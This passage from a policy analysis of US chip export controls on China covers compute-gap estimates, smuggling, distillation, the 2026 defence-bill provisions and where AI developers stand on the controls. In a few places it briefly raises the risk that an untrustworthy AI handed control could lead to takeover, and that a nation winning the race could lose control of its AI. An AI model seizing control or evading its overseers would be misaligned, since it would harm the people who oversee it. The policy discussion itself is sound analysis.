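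Independent estimates are similar. Rhodium Group calculates that firm enforcement and an end to H200 licences would widen the gap in 2027 from six-fold to 12-fold. This supports Anthropic's 11-fold figure for strict enforcement, but not for the situation when Anthropic wrote. Feith, of the Hudson Institute think tank, says that Nvidia's leading chips are each five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the difference could grow to 17 times by 2027. That makes Huawei's low total plausible, since a chipmaker with weaker chips has to produce many more of them to keep up. But these forecasts are based on roadmaps, and chipmakers in both countries often miss their targets.

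### How long a lead does a compute gap buy?

A simple formula converts a gap in compute into time. Suppose that the United States has R times as much compute as China, and that Chinese compute grows by a factor g every year. After t years China has gᵗ times its present compute, and it reaches today's American level when gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln R / ln g.

The table is an illustration with round growth rates, not a forecast.

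| Compute gap (R) | Lag if compute grows 5-fold a year | Lag if compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 14 months |
| 6-fold | 13 months | 23 months |
| 11-fold | 18 months, or about 1.5 years | 31 months, or about 2.6 years |
| 17-fold | 21 months | 37 months |

The lag grows slowly as the gap widens. Increasing the American advantage from six-fold to 11-fold nearly doubles it but adds only five to eight months to the lag. Fast growth also shortens the lag that any given gap produces. This is a drawback for a policy meant for the critical period, when companies will be building data centres as quickly as they can.

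Anthropic's forecast of 12 to 24 months fits the 11-fold row if compute grows quickly. However, the formula already overstates the lag in 2026. For a six-fold gap, it gives a lag of at least 13 months, while government tests that year found that the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind. If the real lag remained the same fraction of the calculated lag, an 11-fold gap would put China only five to 11 months behind.

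The formula leaves out several things that could explain the difference. Chinese developers can use ideas from American ones, so they can match an American result with less compute than the first company needed. Distillation reduces the compute needed even further. The United States also divides its compute among several competing developers and uses much of it to serve customers, so having 11 times as much compute in total doesn't mean that an American training run gets 11 times as much as a Chinese one.

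Another omission works in the other direction, because the formula treats compute as the only thing that accumulates. If AI does most AI research, the country with more compute can run more artificial researchers, which find better algorithms and so make each chip more productive. The lead could then grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. Whether the advantage compounds in this way matters more than the exact size of the gap, and companies disagree about it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, expected self-improvement to be just another step in normal AI development, Rhodium Group reports, while Anthropic expects the advantage to compound.

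### Smuggling and distillation

Chip smuggling is a large business. Anthropic cites a case in which US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian firms to its list of restricted foreign companies. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American compute. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. If those reports are accurate, enforcement was weak partly because officials lacked the will to act.

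Enforcing the controls is also hard. The American Action Forum, a think tank sceptical of the controls, writes that officials cannot track AI chips effectively at scale and that buyers hide behind subsidiaries and intermediaries. Chips are small, valuable and useful to anyone with a data centre, so a ban lets dealers charge a high price for moving them. More money for inspectors would help, and so would the new licence requirement for five countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion.

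The worst effect of smuggling on safety may be to make a future agreement harder to verify. If the United States and China ever agree to limit training, each will need to know where the other's chips are. Legal sales leave a record of the buyer, and H200 exporters must also list the foreign companies that will use the chips remotely, while smugglers try to leave no record. A ban that smugglers can evade could therefore leave China with fewer chips overall but more that nobody can trace.

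Rented chips are easier to monitor than sold ones. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia, outside China's control, can see how much compute a tenant uses and can cut the tenant off. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, Washington allows Chinese companies to rent compute, but only from large American cloud companies. China would get more compute than under a ban, but Washington would know how much and could end the arrangement quickly. BIS could license this under the November rule, though the rule was not written for that purpose.

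Developers can distill a model, which means training their own model on its answers, without importing chips. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers collect these answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies. This saves them much of the cost of research and data collection. Export controls affect distillation only indirectly, because a developer still needs a minimum amount of compute to train on the answers. Most of the work of preventing it falls to American developers, who have to detect and close the accounts.

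*US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their blocks on model copying in 2026. If these blocks work, they weaken the AI Futures Project's argument that an American slowdown would slow China too, because that argument depends on Chinese developers copying American models.

### Would China simply make its own chips?

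The most common objection to controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the controls to leave Chinese developers with fewer chips in the short term but give Beijing a stronger reason to speed up domestic production. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) similarly concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner wants narrower restrictions combined with steady investment in American innovation.

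Anthropic replies that China's big programmes for chip independence began years before the controls, and that these programmes have not overcome the lack of advanced chipmaking machines. The H200 episode supports the first point. When Washington offered China good chips, Beijing restricted the imports to protect its own industry, even though Chinese companies wanted more compute. Lifting all controls would probably not persuade Beijing to give up on self-sufficiency. Beijing may be this committed because of the controls, since losing access to chips in 2022 gave it good reason to fear losing access again. But in that case the harm has already happened, and the objection is a better argument against having imposed controls in 2022 than for removing them in 2026.

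Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. The projected ratio depends heavily on Chinese factories.

| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
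| Enforce strict controls | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead whether China's chip factories grow slowly or quickly, provided the controls don't affect that growth. If the controls themselves cause the fast growth, the gap is five-fold whether the United States rents compute to a China whose factories grow slowly or enforces controls against a China whose factories grow quickly. The United States would then have lost the rental revenue without widening its lead by 2030.

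Controls would have a larger effect in 2027, because new Chinese factories will not have had time to matter. Rhodium Group expects a 12-fold gap under strict controls, compared with a peak of about seven-fold under the more permissive policy. By the formula above, that difference equals roughly four to seven months. People who expect transformative AI by 2028 need only a temporary delay, so they tend to find the case for controls stronger than people who expect it in the late 2030s.

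Selling chips could also give Washington influence over China. Jensen Huang argued that China should depend on American technology, because tighter controls would make it self-reliant sooner. If China did depend on American chips, Washington could threaten to cut off supplies. But Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power to avoid that dependence. Washington would also lose this influence once it cut off supplies, while China would keep the chips and the models it had trained with them.

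China can also retaliate. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares the strength of China and the rich democracies in each layer of the AI industry. It rates the democracies dominant in semiconductors but China dominant in critical raw materials, which chip and defence companies need. Fear of retaliation is one reason Rhodium Group expects Washington to end up with a muddled policy between strict enforcement and open trade. A policy that changes every few months might be the worst option for safety, because China would keep building its own industry while still getting many of the chips.

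### Why the AI Futures Project is unsure

Marsh writes on the AI Futures Project's blog that chip controls might do good or harm overall. The group's members disagree, and the uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing which of the group's plans the world will follow.

Under Marsh's Plan B, in which the US government builds up a lead so that it can spend time on safety, export controls are probably useful, at least when transformative AI is close, because they keep a significant amount of compute from China. Under Plan A, the verified slowdown, the same controls make verification harder. They encourage smuggling, which hides chips from inspectors, and Chinese production, which adds chips that the United States cannot count as they leave the factory. Marsh considers Plan A much safer but also the least likely, so it is difficult to weigh the controls' harm under Plan A against their benefit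 under Plan B.

Marsh finds controls on chipmaking equipment "somewhat more promising". A chip ban makes Chinese customers turn to Chinese chipmakers, whose sales then pay for better factories, while an equipment ban makes those factories harder to build. Equipment is also easier to control, because the most advanced machines come only from ASML and need regular servicing by its engineers. Anthropic also wants tighter equipment controls, especially on deep ultraviolet machines, an older type that China can still obtain in some cases. Marsh warns that in the long run an equipment ban may speed up the progress of China's own toolmakers enough to outweigh its benefits.

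Marsh's other preferred option is to allow exports of chips that contain verification hardware. One example is location attestation, in which a chip answers coded messages from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. If BIS licensed only chips with this feature, each sale to China would add to the stock of chips that inspectors could later find, and buyers would have a reason to prefer legal chips to smuggled ones. Combined with equipment controls, this policy would let China have computing power that others can monitor while slowing its production of chips that can't be monitored.

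The January rule for the H200 doesn't require chips to report their location. BIS requires a laboratory to test how powerful the chips are before export, but after delivery it relies mainly on the customer to keep unauthorised users out. Adding a location requirement would be a modest change to the rule's text, but getting Beijing to agree would be harder. Beijing has been reluctant to admit even ordinary H200s and would object strongly to chips that report their location to an American server. Engineers would also have to make the hardware hard to tamper with, because the Chinese state could put a great deal of effort into defeating it.

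*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published after Marsh's post, recommends enforcing the existing controls. Someone who doubts that the controls should exist could still agree, because badly enforced controls are the worst kind for verification. They create a black market without keeping many chips out.

### Could controls make a deal with China harder?

Marsh also worries about bargaining. A country accepts a deal only if it does better than it would by continuing to race. The two countries can share only the surplus, which is the deal's value beyond what they would both get by racing. If this surplus is small, a minor dispute can use it up.

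The following numbers are invented to show how this works. A deal is worth 10 in total to the two governments, and the last column assumes they split the remainder equally.

| Situation | US fallback | Chinese fallback | Left to share | Result for the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 and 4.5 |
| Controls move advantage from China to the US | 6 | 1 | 3 | 7.5 and 2.5 |
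| Controls help the US more than they hurt China | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8.5 and 1.5 |

In the second situation, the United States gains exactly what China loses, so the total to be shared stays the same and the controls only give the United States a better deal. Supporters of controls usually have something like this in mind when they say that a lead would strengthen America's bargaining position.

In the third situation, racing has become more attractive for the two countries combined, so they gain less from a deal. If checking compliance reduces that combined gain by 2, through money spent and secrets exposed, a deal is still worth making in the first two situations, where a gain of 3 remains, but not in the third. China, in the weaker position, might badly want an agreement, but the United States would see no reason to sign.

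Which case is closest to reality depends on why the United States and China have not yet reached an agreement. Marsh suggests that if the United States wants a deal and China is stalling, a stronger American position may get China to negotiate. If both already want a deal, making the race less risky for the United States could remove its reason to compromise. As of late 2026, the Trump administration has agreed to an incident hotline with China but opposes binding international rules on AI, so American reluctance is at least as large an obstacle as Chinese reluctance.

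If export controls really made racing safer, an agreement would offer less additional benefit, which isn't bad in itself. But governments bargain according to what they believe racing without an agreement is worth, and they can misjudge it. An American president who thinks a 12-fold compute advantage guarantees victory may overlook the risk that the winner loses control of its own AI, and so value racing at twice what it is really worth. The United States would then turn down an agreement that would have left both countries better off. A developer that promotes controls by describing how large the American lead could be makes this mistake more likely, unless it is equally clear about the danger from American models.

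### What have controls done to Chinese developers so far?

Until late 2026, the controls had a visible effect on China's chips but much less on its models. In August 2026, Goujon and colleagues rated China at parity with the United States and its partners in AI models, but rated the United States and its partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Epoch AI's record since 2023 shows Chinese models an average of seven months behind US models. That gap has not steadily widened, even though the first sweeping controls date from October 2022.

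The American Action Forum points to DeepSeek as a sign that clever engineering can make up for scarce compute. Anthropic answers that Chinese developers never had to manage without American chips, and cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips banned from sale to China. Both explanations of DeepSeek's progress are probably partly true. Because the controls up to 2026 were leaky, their record is weak evidence of what strict controls would do.

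November 2026 provided better evidence, because access to rented chips, licensed H200s and American models all tightened within a few weeks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai had been expected to release GLM-5.5 that month but may not do so until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot AI's releases could grow from six months to 12 or longer. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow, while Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and return to its earlier pace in 2028. The article also includes an analyst's view that American chip curbs are the cause.

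These delays suggest that compute does limit Chinese developers, as Anthropic argues. Tencent and Alibaba were telling investors bad news about their own businesses, which is more credible than a lobbyist's forecast. It is much less clear which measure caused the delays. The blocks on distillation tightened at about the same time as the chip rule, and data centres that already served Chinese companies still had until February to obtain a licence. Some companies may have been reacting to restrictions they expected, or to Beijing's own limits on H200 imports.

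Z.ai could also use the extra months to improve GLM-5.5 with the chips it has, so a late release does not necessarily mean a weaker model. Ahmed estimates a lag of up to nine months, which is just outside the range that government testers measured earlier in the year and well short of what Anthropic hopes for. If Chinese developers are still less than a year behind in late 2027, after a year of strict enforcement, Anthropic's forecast will look too optimistic.

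Even if export controls do delay Chinese developers, American developers may not use the extra time to improve safety. EconoTimes expects the slower Chinese releases to give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep professional customers and develop more valuable services. Companies normally use a lead this way, and the export rules don't require American developers to spend any of it on testing.

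## Which developers support chip export controls, and why do they differ?

Anthropic is the only leading American developer that campaigns publicly for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, leads the opposition. OpenAI asked for strict controls in March 2025 but had gone quiet by October 2026. The change came after Nvidia bought a large stake in OpenAI and President Trump began allowing more sales to China, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more. The other large developers have said little about China. By December 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia, Congress was close to passing some of the measures Anthropic wanted.

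### What Anthropic has asked for since 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House proposals for the administration's AI action plan, including restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a chip that the export rules did not then cover. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's best chips for initial training but very good at generating text, which Anthropic said matters because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts. Anthropic also asked for more money for BIS to enforce the rules, and for anti-smuggling agreements with countries that host very large data centres full of American chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls*.

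Some of the proposals would have affected Anthropic itself. It warned that the theft of a single frontier model could seriously damage the whole export control system, and urged the government to consider security requirements for developers.

A month later Anthropic backed the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced some limits, and adversaries such as China faced strict controls. In Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the company asked for three changes:

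- Middle-tier countries with secure data centres should be able to get more chips through agreements between governments.
- Buyers in those countries should need a licence for smaller orders. The rule let them buy the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without one, so a smuggler could place several orders just under the limit.
- BIS should get more money for enforcement.

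The first change would have loosened the rule for some countries. Nvidia had attacked the rule on the day it appeared and praised Trump, according to *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

Anthropic then opposed the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. Amodei told an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports. The comparison is overdone, because most uses of AI chips are harmless, but it made Anthropic's position clear. In May, Anthropic made the same case at length in its essay *2028*.

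In July 2026, Google and OpenAI joined dozens of others in signing an open letter in support of open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes how isolated this left the company. Amodei published a reply on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, but wrote that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". He also wanted action against smuggling and distillation, and stronger safety testing for all models, open or closed.

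### What the other developers have asked for

In March 2025 OpenAI's position was close to Anthropic's. It told the administration that it supported keeping China under "strict export controls". Its June 2026 framework for federal AI policy had only one line on the subject, which called on the government to "strengthen export controls" and did not name China. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) compares the two documents.

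Google and Microsoft, which both rent out computing power around the world, objected to the Diffusion Rule in early 2025 because they thought it would lose them business in friendly countries. Google told the White House that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. Neither company was asking to sell chips to China. Later that year, Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The bill would have helped Microsoft directly, because it buys enormous numbers of chips.

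Meta and xAI have not campaigned publicly on chip exports, and neither has taken a prominent position on the bills that Congress debated in 2026.

Executives of Chinese developers have talked about the shortage of chips more than about American policy. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Anthropic cites such remarks as evidence that controls work. In China, criticism of the controls comes mainly from the government, which in July 2026 denounced the bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

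### Three bills in Congress

The 2026 debate was about three bills that members of Congress wanted to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law than one that has to pass alone.

| Bill | What it would require | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
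| AI OVERWATCH Act | The Commerce Department must notify Congress and wait through a review period before it licenses powerful chips for adversary countries | Delays or blocks Nvidia's best chips |
| Chip Security Act | Companies must track the location of their advanced AI chips | Makes smuggling harder |
| MATCH Act | The US government must press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | Slows China's own chip production |

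Accounts of the AI OVERWATCH Act differ slightly. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* describes an 18-month review, shortened from two years. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In both accounts, Nvidia could not sell China its best chips during that time.

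Marsh of the AI Futures Project prefers equipment controls, or chips that inspectors can locate, to a simple ban on chips. The MATCH Act resembles the first option and the Chip Security Act resembles the second, but the sponsors of the Chip Security Act want tracking to stop smugglers, not to verify an agreement with China.

The bills had broad support before the developers began arguing about them publicly. All three passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee with substantial bipartisan support. In July, Republican Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), and the other two soon joined it. White House officials gave technical advice on the text, which does not mean they supported it. Outside Congress, supporters included the conservative groups Heritage Action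 and American Compass.

### Anthropic leaves its trade group

Around the start of September 2026, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a large trade association in Washington, asked Congress to remove all three bills from the defence package. It argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets, and called the 18-month review "an eternity". Anthropic supported the bills and ended its ITI membership.

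ITI replied that its members had reached a broad consensus against the bills, which it said "undermine the American tech stack". The phrase refers to the combination of American chips, cloud services and models that the industry sells abroad. Axios names Google, OpenAI and Nvidia among ITI's members.

The trade group's position doesn't establish what Google or OpenAI thinks. A trade group can reach a consensus when a few members care a great deal and the rest don't object, and Nvidia clearly cared. OpenAI had called for stronger export controls in its own framework that summer, while its trade group was asking Congress to drop three bills that would strengthen them. OpenAI could have corrected the impression that it shared the group's position by endorsing one of the bills, or by leaving the group as Anthropic did.

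In October Politico reported that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits, citing congressional aides and lobbyists who knew the company's position. According to Stan, one aide said the company had once supported the effort but its position had become "a bit more fuzzy". Aides who wanted OpenAI's help had a reason to embarrass it, and they spoke anonymously. But the report is probably right, because the company's published documents had already moved in the same direction.

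Nvidia was far more active. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both chipmakers lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that their interest in profit could override national security.

### What reached the final defence bill

Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported restricting China's access to advanced chips, while Nvidia has criticized the controls. "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the controls help democracies keep their lead in AI. OpenAI's March 2025 policy proposal to the US government also called for promoting exports of American AI to allied countries. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said they had spurred Chinese competitors.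 Commercial interests may explain part of the disagreement, since Nvidia loses sales under the controls, while Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese developers who need the chips.

The affair increased support in Congress for limiting chip exports. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times, quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson on a "developing consensus" for such limits. By then, lawmakers were also pressing for a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. BIS restricted large rentals by regulation a week later.

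On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three in the defense bill.

House Republicans published the compromise text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency, describes two of its provisions:

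- The Commerce Department must refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies located or registered in countries of concern, which include China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea.
- Total shipments of the chips covered by a second limit may not exceed, for China and Macau together, 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

These provisions address the same issues as the AI OVERWATCH Act. RIA Novosti does not mention chip tracking or chipmaking equipment. Given the leaders' agreement, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act probably survived in some form, but the agreement does not establish what they now require.

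The 50% limit closely resembles the one BIS set for the H200 in January. The bill's supporters wanted a more durable limit, since BIS could drop its own rule whenever the administration changed its mind, but only Congress can repeal a law. The bill still falls short of what Amodei asked for, because Nvidia could apparently keep selling chips below the top level to China. It also still needed Congress's approval and the president's signature.

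Developers seem to have had limited influence on this result. OpenAI's silence did not stop the bills. Anthropic's support helped show that the technology industry was divided, but the bills were in the Senate package before Anthropic left ITI, and the last obstacles fell after the scandal at Nvidia.

### Nvidia's case against the controls

Jensen Huang has argued for years that export controls help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In May 2025 he valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and told investors that American companies were effectively shut out of it. That September he called for fewer controls so that Nvidia could compete in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* (2025).

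In written remarks to two House committees on 1 December 2026, Huang repeated his argument that if American suppliers cannot sell in China, Huawei gets a protected market in which to grow and set technical standards. He compared this with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier of equipment. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts his case with Amodei's.

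China's limits on H200 imports weaken this argument, because they give Huawei a partly protected market whatever the US decides. Huang could answer that China might ease them if US policy were more predictable, but there is little sign of that so far.

Nvidia has a clear financial interest, but Huang is mostly defending sales that Nvidia hopes to make later, because China is now a small part of its business. China accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue in the 2026 fiscal year (The Next Web, 2026). H200 shipments to Chinese customers brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, although licensed sales grew in the following quarter.

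Nvidia's objection to tracking chips has changed the most. In August 2025, after members of Congress and the White House had proposed location checks, the company said that building "backdoors and kill switches" into chips would be a gift to hackers (Taipei Times, 2025). By December 2025 it had built location-checking technology. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) cites software experts who thought a chip's location could be checked without making the chip less secure.

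Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's interview with the committees, by announcing that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool that verifies where its chips are and who is using them. The programme will cover more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also said it would support Congress in deciding which chips companies may sell to countries of concern, and how many. Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, calls this a pivot. If Nvidia can track chips for its own programme, it is hard to argue that a law requiring it to track them would be dangerous, although a badly drafted law could require something riskier than Nvidia's tool.

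In his statement to Congress, Huang accepted that national security must set the boundaries but still argued against tighter controls. He also wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, notes that Blackwell chips had turned up the week before in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Some lawmakers accused him of "willful blindness", according to KKTV's *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026). These doubts about Nvidia's compliance with the rules have no bearing on whether Huang is right about Huawei.

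### Why do the developers differ?

The common explanations for the split between Anthropic and the other developers are beliefs about risk, dependence on Nvidia, relations with the president, and the wish for protection from Chinese rivals.

Anthropic and Nvidia differ quite clearly in their beliefs about risk. Amodei expects AI to speed up its own development, so a small lead in chips could become decisive, while Huang has described self-improvement as an ordinary step. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, made a similar distinction in August 2026 when he wrote that "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute" (Fortune, 2026).

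However, beliefs explain OpenAI's change poorly. Its leaders became more alarmed in public between 2025 and 2026. Altman said in February 2026 that early superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and in August OpenAI paused a training run because of a model's hacking ability. If OpenAI had favoured strict controls because AI was dangerous, it should have favoured them more by then. Its leaders may have stopped believing that the controls work, but they have not said so.

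The desire for protection from Chinese rivals does not explain the split any better. Every American developer gains if Chinese companies have fewer chips, so this motive can explain why a developer would support controls but not why two developers would disagree. Chinese competition was also stronger when OpenAI went quiet than it had been in March 2025. Anthropic may lose more customers to cheap Chinese models than OpenAI does, because it earns a larger share of its revenue from programmers and businesses while OpenAI has a huge consumer product, but that would not explain a change in OpenAI's position.

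Nvidia's money and the president's policy remain, and both changed over the same period.

| Date | OpenAI's position | Nvidia's ties to OpenAI | US policy on chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Supports "strict export controls" on China | Main supplier of chips | H20 sales legal, stronger chips restricted |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Asks the White House in October to loosen some export rules for safety testing | Nvidia announces a plan to invest | Trump allows H20 sales for a share of the revenue, then H200 sales |
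| June 2026 | One line, without naming China | $30 billion stake, finalised in February | H200 licences decided case by case |
| October 2026 | Quiet, according to Politico's sources | Guarantee of up to $105 billion, agreed in August | The same, with tighter limits before Congress |

The guarantee covers the first phase of a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, and Nvidia will be the only chip supplier there. OpenAI agreed to the guarantee after its June framework had dropped China, so the guarantee can explain the later silence but probably not the softer wording. The $30 billion stake came before both the softer wording and the silence.

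Comparing OpenAI with other developers gives a little evidence about whether reliance on Nvidia keeps developers quiet. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two months later Amodei compared selling Nvidia's chips to China with arming North Korea. An investment from Nvidia therefore doesn't always keep a developer quiet, although Anthropic depends less on Nvidia because it also trains on chips from Google and Amazon. Google designs its own AI chips and has not campaigned for the bills either, so a developer can stay quiet without relying on Nvidia. Google's reason may be that the new rules would affect its data centres abroad.

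The only direct evidence about OpenAI's motives is one anonymous lobbyist's reading. The lobbyist told Politico that the company "got the message" and that there was "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment", Stan reports. Concern about offending Nvidia could also have played a part, because Trump is close to Huang and publicly pushed for his return as chief executive, so offending one may mean offending both.

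Anthropic has been willing to defy the president on chips. Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which favours chip controls, on 11 June 2026, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models the next day (Fudan University, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*, 2026). There is no evidence that the essay caused the restrictions, which followed a reported jailbreak. But three months later Anthropic left ITI over bills that the president's favourite chipmaker opposed, even though it now knew how much damage the administration could do to it. A company already out of favour may also feel that it has less to lose by speaking up.

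The next few months could help show which of the two explanations is better. Nvidia has said it will support limits set by Congress, so agreeing with them carries less commercial risk. If OpenAI welcomes the defence bill's chip provisions only after the president has signed it, fear of the president would be the better explanation. If it stays quiet even then, its ties to Nvidia would look more important, though it might see no advantage in discussing a settled question.

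### Is Anthropic's position self-serving?

Chip controls would weaken Anthropic's cheaper Chinese competitors. In October 2025 Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to get regulation that would favour it. More people came to suspect this in July 2026 because Anthropic had refused to sign the open-weights letter.

Amodei answered in his July statement that a ban on Chinese open models in American businesses would protect companies like his from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He rejected the ban because criminals and hostile governments would ignore it. Fortune (2026) reports that he called such a ban protectionist, and also raises the question of whether the companies that did sign the letter were sincere.

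The reply is partly convincing. If Anthropic wanted only to keep out cheap rivals, banning their models in its largest market would help it sooner and more reliably than limiting chips, which takes months or years to affect the models. But a ban would have been very unpopular with Anthropic's customers and hard to enforce, so the company gave up little by opposing it. Chip controls would also weaken Chinese competitors in every country, which a ban in the United States would not do.

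Anthropic's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives. It stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, left an influential trade group, and repeatedly criticised a supplier that had agreed to invest in it and a president who had already shut down its best products. A company interested only in profit might have done as OpenAI did, since it would benefit from the bills whether or not it campaigned for them. Anthropic could still expect some benefit, because a reputation for taking danger seriously helps it recruit researchers and win cautious customers.

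Anthropic's support for the controls would be more convincing if the company also accepted limits on what it could do with the lead. Amodei's proposal in September that developers in democratic countries agree to limit their pace is a step in that direction, because the limits would bind Anthropic too.

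## Should developers seek safety coordination with China, and what have they tried?

American developers have good reason to prepare for a safety agreement with China, but only the two governments can make one. The developers' contact with Chinese experts has been limited to a few unofficial meetings and some scientific conferences, and they have no publicly known joint safety project with a Chinese developer. The governments went further in 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on AI development.

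### Three views on when to bargain

Anthropic thinks the United States should get far ahead of China in AI before it negotiates. In its paper *2028*, Anthropic wrote that it supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and that they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead in capabilities. It expects democracies to get better terms from authoritarian states if they negotiate from strength.

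Marsh, writing for the AI Futures Project, wants the US government to prepare a deal now, because every year adds chips that inspectors would have to find. Marsh expects that once AI speeds up its own development, the leading country will have to choose between racing on and handing control to an AI that may not be trustworthy, sabotaging its rivals, and making a deal with them. Marsh thinks that handing over control would probably end in AI takeover and that sabotage could start a world war, so the United States should keep a deal possible. In a small initial agreement, the countries could tell each other about their AI progress and check each other's large data centres, without either having to slow down.

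Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI, have drafted a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would keep the halt in place until researchers could make such a system safely, which might take decades.

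| View | What comes first | What developers would have to accept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead first, then talk (Anthropic) | The United States widens its lead | Nothing until the talks begin | The leader may see no need for a deal, and time may run out |
| Prepare a deal now (Marsh) | Both countries learn to inspect each other | Inspection of large data centres | Developers may build dangerous models in the meantime |
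| Stop first (MIRI) | Both countries halt large training runs | A ban on much of their research | Neither government wants it |

### What would stopping involve?

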